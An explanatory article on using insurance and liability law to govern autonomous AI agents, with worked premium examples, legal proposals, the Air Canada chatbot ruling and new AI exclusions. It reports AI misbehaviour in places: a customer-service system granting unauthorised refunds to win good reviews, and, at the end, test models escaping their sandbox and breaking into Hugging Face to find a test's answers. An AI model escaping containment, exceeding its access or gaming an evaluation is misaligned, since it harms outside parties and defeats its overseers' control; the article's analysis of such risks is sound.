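# Insurance as a way to govern autonomous AI agents

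## What does it mean to govern AI agents through insurance?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it, and acts with little or no human supervision. Governing such agents through insurance means using insurers' ordinary business to make the agents safer. An insurer that agrees to pay for the losses an agent causes has a reason to find out how risky the agent is. It can charge more for a riskier agent, demand precautions, or refuse coverage. The deployer, which is the organisation using the agent, then has a financial reason to choose a safer agent or supervise its current one more closely. These incentives apply to people and companies, since an agent has no money of its own to lose. Insurers have long treated householders in the same way. A home insurer, for example, may require locks on the doors and windows before it covers the contents.

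The idea has gained interest because agents now act directly on the world. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling agents at the moment they act, describes systems that plan multi-step tasks, use outside tools and change an organisation's records without a person approving each step. Their mistakes can cost money before anyone notices. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, mentions a customer-service system that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews.

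### The parts of an insurance policy

A shop with a refund agent of that kind will serve as an example, with invented figures. The agent reads customers' complaints and pays refunds from the shop's account. In any year there is a 10% chance that it wrongly pays out $200,000, and a 1% chance that a worse fault costs $3 million. The shop's expected loss, meaning the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size and added up, is therefore

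0.10 × $200,000 + 0.01 × $3,000,000 = $50,000 a year.

The shop could afford to lose $50,000 every year, but it might not survive losing $3 million in one week, so it buys insurance. It pays a fixed price, the premium, and the insurer takes on part of the uncertain loss. The size of that part depends on the deductible, which is the amount of each loss that the shop bears before the insurer pays, and on the policy limit, which is the most that the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million, the insurer pays $150,000 after the smaller mishap. After the larger one, it pays $1 million and the shop bears the other $2 million. The insurer's expected payments are 0.10 × $150,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $25,000 a year, which leaves the shop with the other half of the expected loss.

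The insurer must charge more than $25,000 to pay its staff, hold capital against a bad year and make a profit. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses similar policies in a computer simulation of firms adopting AI. Its insurer pays a set share of a firm's AI losses above the deductible, up to the limit. The premium is the expected loss plus a charge for unusually bad periods and another for expenses.

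An exclusion removes a kind of loss from coverage. The shop's insurer might exclude refunds that criminals obtain by tricking the agent, or any loss that occurs after an employee switches off the agent's spending cap. The second exclusion works much like a safety rule, since the shop knows it will have to pay for any losses itself while the cap is off.

Policies also differ in whose losses they pay for. First-party coverage pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the money that left the shop's account. Third-party coverage, or liability insurance, pays claims that other people bring against the policyholder. Suppose the shop also sells goods for small traders, and its agent refunds their customers out of the traders' money. The traders may sue the shop, and first-party coverage would not pay their claims.

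Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. If this insurer sold the same policy to 400 shops, it would expect to pay out $10 million a year. But if all 400 agents ran on the same general-purpose AI model, a faulty update from the model provider, the company behind the model, could cause the smaller mishap at every shop in the same week. The insurer would then owe $60 million. A reinsurer would pay part of that, and it might set its own terms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for a market in agent insurance, recommends that reinsurers encourage or require the insurers they cover to insist on certain minimum controls.

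### From a loss to safer conduct

Insurance makes the refund agent safer only if several things happen in order, and each depends on a condition that may not hold.

The chain begins with a harm that creates a clear cost, such as wrongly paid refunds. If the agent instead gives thousands of customers slightly bad advice, the harm may be real but never result in a bill. Some injuries are also hard to price. The legal scholar Anat Lior observes in *Insuring AI* (2022) that money alone cannot compensate for every bodily or emotional injury.

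Next, the cost has to fall on someone who can reduce the risk. The shop automatically bears the loss of its own money. It bears the cost of harm to others only if the law makes it liable. Lior therefore holds that liability insurance requires liability rules, because a business that nobody can sue has little to insure against. The choice of rule is a separate dispute, but the party who pays should control the risk. Lior gives the example of a person who owns a self-driving car but does not drive it. Charging that owner a higher premium will hardly make the car safer, because the manufacturer designed the system that drives. Control over the refund agent is shared, since the shop sets the spending cap and the model provider shaped the model's tendency to please customers.

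That party must then buy coverage, but it may prefer not to. Very large technology companies can absorb most losses themselves, and Lior expects some of them to go without insurance unless the law requires it. A company with few assets also has less reason to insure, because it can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. Customers may instead push companies to buy coverage. In the opinion piece *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe smaller AI vendors that need insurance to win contracts from large companies, and that must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for this kind of insurance, and Trout is a consultant to it, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument.

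Once the shop applies, the insurer has to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one and set its terms accordingly, which is called underwriting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a plan in which nearly everything else supports this work. Records of past incidents show what losses cost, and standards and audits help separate better applicants from worse ones. Performance tests give a rough probability of failure, and red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, indicates how bad a failure could be. The policy's wording determines which of these losses the insurer covers. The paper calls the rest of the plan "an exercise in futility" if insurers cannot price agents at a profit.

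At present this is probably the weakest point in the chain. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to price and insure agents' mistakes, had to assume loss sizes because systematic claim histories for agents do not yet exist. It used cyber insurance claims to identify what a loss consists of, reports of software failures to identify how systems break down, and AI incident databases to identify the kinds of harm AI causes. It used a collection of known monetary losses only to check the scale of the assumed sizes. It used none of these records to measure how often agents fail. Lior expects the shortage of data to ease as more AI systems go into use. She is less hopeful about what she calls the black-box problem, which is that nobody can fully trace how such a system reaches a decision, so its next mistake is hard to foresee even with many past ones on record.

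An insurer that cannot tell good risks from bad faces adverse selection, the tendency of a uniform price to attract risky buyers and drive away safe ones. Suppose half of the shops run careful agents and cost the insurer an average of $10,000 a year each, while the other half run careless agents and cost it $40,000 each. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges every shop a little over $25,000. This is a poor deal for the careful shops, and many leave. The insurer then has to raise the price towards $40,000 for those who remain, and the careful shops never get a lower price for being careful.

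Finally, the price or a condition of the policy must change what the shop does. The obstacle is moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care because someone else bears the loss. For example, having an employee approve every refund above $500 might cost the shop $8,000 a year in staff time and cut the chance of the $200,000 mishap from 10% to 4%. An uninsured shop would adopt this rule because it would save $12,000 a year in expected losses. An insured shop with a fixed premium would not, because it would save only $3,000 a year in expected deductible payments (0.06 × $50,000), while the insurer would save the other $9,000.

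Insurance has made this shop less safe. According to Lior, worries about this effect were so strong in the nineteenth century that insurance was considered a violation of public policy. The insurer can correct the problem by taking $9,000 off the premium of any shop that has the approval rule, or by making the rule a condition of coverage. In either case, it needs a way to check that the employee actually reviews the refunds.

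### Two problems among groups of agents

The shop's agent has so far dealt only with people, but agents will increasingly deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure that may result: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It also names seven risk factors behind such failures. Insurance bears most directly on information asymmetries and network effects. The rest are multi-agent security, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), problems of commitment and trust, selection pressures, and dynamics that make a group of agents unstable.

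Hammond and colleagues define information asymmetry as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to something they do jointly. Their example is the sale of a used car, which the economist George Akerlof made famous in 1970. The seller knows the car's condition, but the buyer does not. A seller with a good car would gladly reveal the truth, but the buyer cannot simply trust the seller, so a sale that would have benefited both may never happen. More capable AI agents won't necessarily solve this problem, because it comes from the parties' incentives. People often get around it by, for instance, paying an independent inspector to look at the car.

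An insurer that tested an agent and then risked its own money on the result might serve as an inspector for everyone who deals with that agent. But the insurer cannot see inside the agent either, and it faces adverse selection because the business it insures knows more about the agent than it does. An insurer that has not solved this problem for itself can tell others little about the agent.

Hammond and colleagues use "network effects" to mean changes in a group's behaviour that arise from its members' traits and the connections between them. A small change in one agent or connection can dramatically alter the whole group's behaviour, and a system that behaves well in isolation can contribute to serious harm as part of a network. To show how errors build up, they had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewriting, the same model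 used the new version to answer ten factual questions about each article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to under 60% by the eighth rewriting, although nobody had tried to introduce a falsehood. Agents also share flaws if a few models power most of them, so a false complaint that extracts a refund from one shop's agent may work on hundreds of others. For an insurer, this is accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses on many policies at once.

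Economists use "network effects" in a different sense, for products that become more valuable as more people use them, as telephones do. Both senses can apply to the same event, since a popular model may attract users because others already build on it, and the resulting uniformity makes failures more likely to coincide. Here the phrase always has the sense that Hammond and colleagues give it.

Their chapter on governance discusses liability, and notes that it will often be unclear who, if anyone, must pay for harm by a single agent, let alone how to divide responsibility among several. It also discusses identifiers for agents, which could help with monitoring and trust. It does not propose insurance. The case for insurance as a remedy comes from a separate, older literature.

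### How the idea reached AI

Advocates often begin with the history of fire insurance. Trout and colleagues point to the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and spread fire-prevention practices in a city of closely packed wooden houses. But Lior recounts that in the late eighteenth century, fire insurers based their prices for the new factories on their experience of domestic workshops, where the risk was far less concentrated, and lost money until they learned to price the risk properly.

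One of the oldest proposals to insure AI is in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), by the lawyer Curtis Karnow. He argued that courts would be unable to single out a responsible cause when many programs, written by many people, interacted to produce an accident. He proposed a "Turing Registry" that would insure agents and pay for the damage they caused, regardless of fault. For example, it would pay if an insured agent scrambled an airline's database, or reserved five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution. Developers would submit each agent to the registry, which would test what the agent could decide by itself, how it responded to remote instructions and which other systems it might reach. The registry would charge a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence, then place an encrypted certificate in the agent. Airlines and hotels would admit only certified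 agents, so developers would have to join to do business.

Lawmakers took up parts of the idea for physical machines. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission consider compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, along with a compensation fund. In 2018 the United Kingdom extended its compulsory motor insurance to automated vehicles.

Lior's 2022 article makes an early, full case for governing AI in general through insurance. She argues that a special insurance scheme for AI would be impractical because neither regulators nor insurers know enough to design one, and that insurers should instead adapt the policies they already sell for the activities AI takes over. She objects to Karnow's registry on similar grounds, since no insurer has the expertise to judge every kind of AI, whereas motor insurers already know about cars. She thinks manufacturers and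 distributors should buy most of the coverage at first because they are best placed to prevent harm. She would keep insurance compulsory for activities that already require it, such as driving, but sees little reason to require it for a robot vacuum cleaner. She wants government funds to back insurers against extreme losses.

Her examples were mostly vehicles, security robots and hiring algorithms. Later writers applied the idea to agents built on language models. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, treats AI agents as a growing market for insurers, who may lose car insurance business. For some AI harms, it recommends strict liability, which applies even to defendants who were careful. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes something close to Karnow's tariff. Insurers would base premiums on a system's measured level of agency and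 charge more for highly autonomous systems in sensitive fields unless those systems had safety mechanisms.

The boldest proposal, *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), would make insurance the main means of enforcing AI safety rules. Insurers would deny coverage to any system without a safety certificate, leaving it "uninsurable, and therefore commercially unusable". The proposal rests on the claim that insurers enforce discipline in every safety-critical industry. Lior also wants insurers to take on such a role, but she warns that empirical studies so far do not fully support the theory behind it, and that insurers often lack both the incentive and the ability to govern the conduct of those they insure.

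## Who pays when an agent causes harm, and should insurance be compulsory?

A liability policy pays only what the law obliges the policyholder to pay, so an insurer has little reason to prevent harm that victims cannot win compensation for. Suppose the shop's refund agent has a 1% chance each year of sending $3 million of the small traders' money to the wrong people. The traders' expected loss is $30,000 a year. If they would win a lawsuit only one time in ten, the shop's insurer expects to pay $3,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance of the accident saves the traders $15,000 a year but the insurer only $1,500, which would barely cover an inspector's visit.

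The insurer can also lower its claims by making lawsuits harder to win. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cyber insurers whose lawyers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the policyholder less likely to lose in court but also less likely to learn what had gone wrong. Trout, who works for AIUC and so has a stake in the subject, wants disclosure rules and clearer liability to prevent this. He cites industrial injuries in the United States as a precedent. After the law made employers liable in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though other changes in industry probably contributed.

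### The possible defendants

Three kinds of legal rule matter most in deciding who pays when an agent causes harm. Under negligence, victims must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, they must still prove causation but not carelessness. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness, though the victim must still show a defect.

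In the shop's case, the user is the customer who writes to the agent. A customer who tricks it into paying a refund has committed fraud, and the shop can sue. An honest customer whose complaint the agent misreads has done nothing careless and made no product, so the traders have no good claim against them.

The deployer is the more obvious target for a claim. A shop may well be negligent if it switched off its agent's spending cap. If it tested the agent and supervised it sensibly, it may not be, and the traders would then need strict liability to recover anything from it. The European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems in 2020, according to *AI liability directive*, a Parliament page that tracks EU legislation. Product liability normally doesn't apply to the deployer unless it has substantially altered the product.

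The agent developer, which built the refund agent on someone else's model, looks most like a manufacturer. It chose the agent's tools and instructions and could have tested them. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) cites two American cases in which software suppliers could not simply blame their customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against a supplier of hiring software, without deciding whether the software had discriminated. SafeRent, whose software screens tenants, paid $2.3 million to settle a housing discrimination lawsuit, although landlords made the final decisions on applicants.

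The model provider is furthest from the accident and the hardest to sue for negligence. The traders would have to prove what a careful provider would have done differently in training, and then link that failure to particular refunds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues that having to prove fault severely weakens such claims because providers know far more about their systems than claimants do. It has drafted two bills for American states to use as templates. The product liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers, and list weak controls and poor testing among the signs of a defect. The strict liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make these developers pay for catastrophic harm even without negligence or a defect.

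The main argument against strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is persuasive for developers that can recover the cost from their customers, but less so for those that give their models away, because they would pay for the harm while others kept most of the benefit. Under the strict liability bill, as summarized by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a developer that releases its model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use.

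American courts have set few precedents on who owes damages when an agent goes rogue, or on how careful its developer must be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerns a much smaller loss. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the answer linked to another page on the site, where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

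Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, then applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt then filed a claim for $880 (all sums in the case are in Canadian dollars) with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

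In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers found that customers had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract governing its fares, but that defence failed because it never produced the relevant terms.

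Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's misleading answer and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The tribunal clearly rejected the argument that a company can escape responsibility by treating its chatbot as a separate party. But the decision carries little legal weight. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to a small claims court, and other courts need not follow its decisions. Nobody sued the chatbot's supplier, so the tribunal did not decide how a deployer and a developer should share a loss. Nor did it decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. The chatbot only gave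 information, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that wrongly refuses or pays a refund itself.

### Contracts that move the loss

A court's decision about who owes the victim often does not determine who finally pays. Suppose the traders win $3 million from the shop, and the shop blames a flaw in the model. Its contract with the model provider may disclaim responsibility for the model's errors or cap any claim at the fees paid over the past year. If the contract has such a cap and those fees were $20,000, the shop recovers at most $20,000 and bears the rest. The traders never signed that contract, so they can still try to sue the provider. But the contract may also contain an indemnity, a promise by the shop to reimburse the provider for claims by outsiders, in which case the shop would have to cover what the traders win from the provider.

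The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill asserts that leading developers "routinely" use such contracts to pass liability to deployers who have little ability to test the models. This is an advocate's description. To prevent this, the bill would exempt deployers from its new liability and void contracts that force others to indemnify a leading developer.

For an insurer, these clauses can matter as much as the agent's error rate. A policy for the shop covers more risk if the shop has promised to pay claims against the provider, unless the policy excludes liabilities the shop takes on by contract. The indemnity also weakens the provider's incentive to fix the model, at least while the shop has enough money or insurance to pay.

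### Harm by two agents together

Now suppose the shop's agent submits a batch of mistaken refunds, and a payment company's agent approves them without the usual check. Neither error alone would have cost the traders anything, but together the errors cost them $3 million. A court finds both companies negligent and assigns 70% of the fault to the shop and 30% to the payment company. The shop can pay only $500,000.

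Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, which is $2.1 million for the shop and $900,000 for the payment company. The traders collect $500,000 from the shop and $900,000 from the payment company, and lose the remaining $1.6 million. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the full $3 million until the traders have received it. The traders can collect $500,000 from the shop and $2.5 million from the payment company. The payment company then has a claim against the shop for the $1.6 million it paid beyond its own share, but the shop has no money left.

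Joint and several liability therefore protects victims by making the solvent defendant bear the risk that the other can't pay. It also gives the payment company's insurer a reason to care about other companies' agents. The insurer might refuse to cover dealings with agents whose deployers are uninsured, and the insurance requirement would then spread through the network without a law. This liability might also lead the payment company to stop serving small shops.

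The rule helps the traders only after they establish that both companies are liable. If the records do not show what each agent did, a negligence claim may fail against both. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would allow joint and several liability among the companies that build, supply and use a single advanced model, which it calls the "value chain". Two unrelated companies whose agents run on different models might not belong to the same chain.

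### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that enter the market or first go into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury and damage to private property or data. Purely financial losses do not qualify, so it would not cover Moffatt's overpayment or the traders' missing money.

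The European Commission had proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped victims bring fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and presume some causal links. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving such claims to national law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for EU rules after recent incidents with agents.

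The United States has no federal statute that settles liability for AI agents. The Trump administration has favoured existing liability law over new safety rules, though legal experts told Eastland that current law may be too weak for the purpose. Proposals in Congress would place the cost on different parties:

- **AI firms under a duty of care.** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would create this duty, which is the starting point of a negligence claim.
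- **Both developers and those who use the AI.** The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has separate provisions for developers and deployers. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports on a bill that would make agents' operators and developers liable for hacking incidents.
- **Mainly developers.** The CLAIM Act, a draft described by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would make it easier for third parties to sue them.

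VentureBeat reports that the RISE Act would instead shield developers from lawsuits if they disclose information about their training data and evaluation methods.

The SAFE AI Act is also only a discussion draft. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the bill's outline on 19 November, promising civil penalties for violations (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Penalties alone do not compensate victims. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule would put the cost on the companies best able to change the models, but it would also concentrate claims from thousands of deployments on a few developers and their insurers.

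### A company that cannot pay

Clear liability still has little effect on a company with few assets. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court orders. Consider a firm with $1 million in assets whose agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm to strangers. A safeguard costing $100,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.5% and the expected annual harm from $1 million to $250,000, so it is worth buying.

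The firm, however, can lose no more than its $1 million. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $1 million = $20,000 without the safeguard and 0.005 × $1 million = $5,000 with it. The safeguard is therefore not worth it to the firm financially, since it would spend $100,000 to save $15,000. If the accident happens, the victims receive at most 2% of their losses.

Suppose a law now requires the firm to carry $50 million of coverage. For simplicity, the policy has no deductible, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payments, with no charge for expenses.

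| | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | What the firm does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No insurance | $20,000 | $105,000 | Goes without |
| Compulsory coverage, $1 million premium regardless of care | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | Goes without |
| Compulsory coverage, premium based on the firm's own risk | $1,000,000 | $350,000 | Buys the safeguard |

If every firm pays the same premium, compulsory insurance compensates the victims but removes even the small reason the firm had to take care. A deductible cannot fix this, because the firm has only $1 million to pay it with. As with the shop's approval rule, the insurer has to reward or require the safeguard and check that the firm uses it.

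The amount of coverage required also matters. If the law required only $5 million, the safeguard would save the firm $75,000 in premiums and $15,000 in its own expected losses. Even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly, that $90,000 would still be less than the safeguard would cost.

Even crude pricing may affect how much a company uses its agents. Trout argues that premiums based on a company's size and the scale of its deployments would rise with its activity and so discourage reckless expansion. In the example, a $1 million premium might persuade the firm not to run the agent at all, but it would not give the firm a reason to run the agent more safely.

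### The case for and against compulsory coverage

The case for a mandate is strongest where an agent can harm bystanders. A large customer can demand proof of insurance before signing a contract and switch suppliers after an accident, but a bystander can do neither. Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance has much less scope to improve safety for small risks and for harm to a product's own buyers, because market pressure already discourages carelessness there. A mandate also limits adverse selection by preventing careful companies from leaving the insurance pool.

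In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil combines compulsory insurance with tougher liability to address disasters so large that no court could collect the damages afterwards. He proposes strict liability for dangerous AI development, and punitive damages (payments beyond compensation) after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose a developer's practice creates $10 million of expected harm from such disasters and has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. Punitive damages of $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million would make the developer's expected additional payment equal to the harm it would otherwise ignore. Many companies could not pay $100 million, so Weil would also require liability insurance.

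His method requires a court to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Some American states, including California and New York, also generally do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages. Unless the law changed, requiring insurance in those states would do little to cover these damages, which would be the largest part of the bill.

The usual objection to a mandate is that it burdens small firms. Even if its insurer priced the risk perfectly, the firm in the table would pay $350,000 a year for the safeguard and the expected harm. If the agent earned less than that, closing it down would be reasonable. The objection is more serious when the insurer cannot recognise the safeguard and still charges $1 million. A careful firm with a useful agent would then have to close it down, while a large competitor could afford the premium.

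Afroze proposes thresholds that would exempt small firms. Companies would have to join an insurance pool for their industry only if, for example, they used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year or supplied systems that processed more than 100,000 credit applications. Contributions would depend on scale and safety practices. The pool would compensate victims without proof of fault, then recover the money from members that had been negligent or had broken its rules. But thresholds based on volume can miss the firms that most need insurance. An agent with access to one large payment system may make few decisions and still cause $50 million of harm. A threshold based on how much damage an agent could do would better address the judgment-proof problem, though someone would have to estimate that for each agent.

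Lawmakers may also mandate coverage before insurers are willing to sell it. The mandate would then act as a ban, or lawmakers would have to accept policies with low limits and so many exclusions that they protect hardly anyone. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American insurers restricted terrorism coverage or stopped selling it. Trout recounts that major construction projects stalled because lenders required such insurance, and the government had to step in. He therefore opposes a broad mandate with low coverage and would limit any requirement to catastrophic risks from a few leading AI developers. He would also bar them from meeting it through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it is not independent enough to restrain the parent.

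Trout would first encourage those developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If that failed, he would have the government require coverage and make insurers offer it through a shared company. This sequence is easier to defend than immediately requiring coverage for every agent. British insurers could adapt their established motor insurance business to cover automated vehicles, but most deployers of AI agents have no comparable market.

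## Do insurers cover AI agents today?

Many businesses that deploy AI agents already have some coverage for them, though neither they nor their insurers planned it. Their policies do not mention AI, so the general wording may cover an agent's mistakes. This is called silent coverage, and in 2026 many American insurers prepared exclusions to end it. A few specialists sell affirmative coverage, which explicitly includes AI losses and accounts for them in the premium.

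Most of the coverage that exists is probably silent. In a July 2026 report with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. AIUC sells explicit coverage, and the figure is hard to check because insurers rarely ask about agents. The estimate appears in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The analysis also cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that insurers collect little data on their customers' use of AI.

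When a policy covers AI agents without mentioning them, the insurer charges nothing extra for them, however safe or risky they are. It may also fail to learn from its losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that these losses are spread across several kinds of policy, so managers cannot easily see which claims involve AI or where the exposure is growing.

### How ordinary policies treat an agent's mistake

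Ordinary policies each cover a particular kind of event, and an agent's mistake may not fit any of them. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) compares what triggers the main types of policy and identifies where agents are likely to expose gaps in coverage.

| Policy | What it normally pays for | When an agent's mistake may fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Costs and claims after a breach of security or privacy | Nobody broke in, and the agent used access it already had |
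| Professional liability, or "errors and omissions" | Clients' financial losses from faulty services or technology | The policyholder lost its own money, or the victim was not a client |
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as libel | The loss is purely financial |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's leaders over their decisions and statements | The claim concerns the agent's error, not the leaders' conduct |

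Suppose the shop's agent misreads honest complaints and wrongly pays out $200,000 of the shop's own money. The shop could own all four policies and collect nothing, because nobody broke in, no client lost anything, and nobody was hurt. It would have a better chance of collecting if the money belonged to the small traders, because handling their refunds is a service and they could claim under the shop's professional liability policy. A crime policy might pay if a fraudster had tricked the agent, but CSIS notes that most companies do not carry one.

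AI failures that involve no intruder seem to be common. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) describes a review of 357 publicly reported AI incidents by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters. She judged that no standard cyber-security precaution would have helped in 329 of them. Public incidents are not a fair sample of insured losses, but the count suggests that a cyber policy is a poor substitute for insurance that covers agents.

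### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use as the basis for their policies. Since January 2026 it has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes coverage for three kinds of harm "arising out of" generative AI: injuries to people's bodies, damage to property, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to harm from products and completed work. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the exclusions' definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. This would include practically every agent built on a language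 model.

A small amount of AI use may be enough to trigger the CG 40 47 exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate and does the rest of the job without AI. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could invoke the exclusion.

The ISO forms change little for the shop's refund agent, since general liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses anyway. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further by filing an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. CSIS quotes Berkley wording that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, this wording would let the insurer refuse a claim merely because the person suing alleged that AI was involved.

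More than 60 insurance groups, including Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, have filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*. State regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a report by The Information cited by CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

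Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but the insurer must still add it to individual policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions filed by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These records count filings, not policies, so the second figure does not support the headline of an article that repeats it, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). If each form counts separately, 16 insurers filing three forms each in 49 states would produce 2,352 records, even if none of them had sold a policy with an exclusion.

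Nobody has published a reliable count of affected policies. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expected this to become clear only as policies came up for renewal.

### The Hugging Face break-in

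Insurance coverage for an AI agent's actions may depend on a few words in the policy, as an incident in July 2026 shows. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through its internal systems for most of four days. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had been testing models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safety guardrails switched off. According to CSIS, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's answers. They did not touch customer data.

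Both companies' insurance terms are private, but typical clauses show where disputes could arise. Hugging Face would probably turn first to its own cyber policy, which would normally pay for investigating a breach, restoring systems and lost income. The incident looks like a hack because an outsider entered without permission, but the insurer might object that no person carried out an attack. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that companies are trying to work out whether an autonomous system fits the usual definitions of a cyber attacker. Hugging Face should win this argument if its policy requires only unauthorised access, but the result is less certain if the policy requires an attack by a person.

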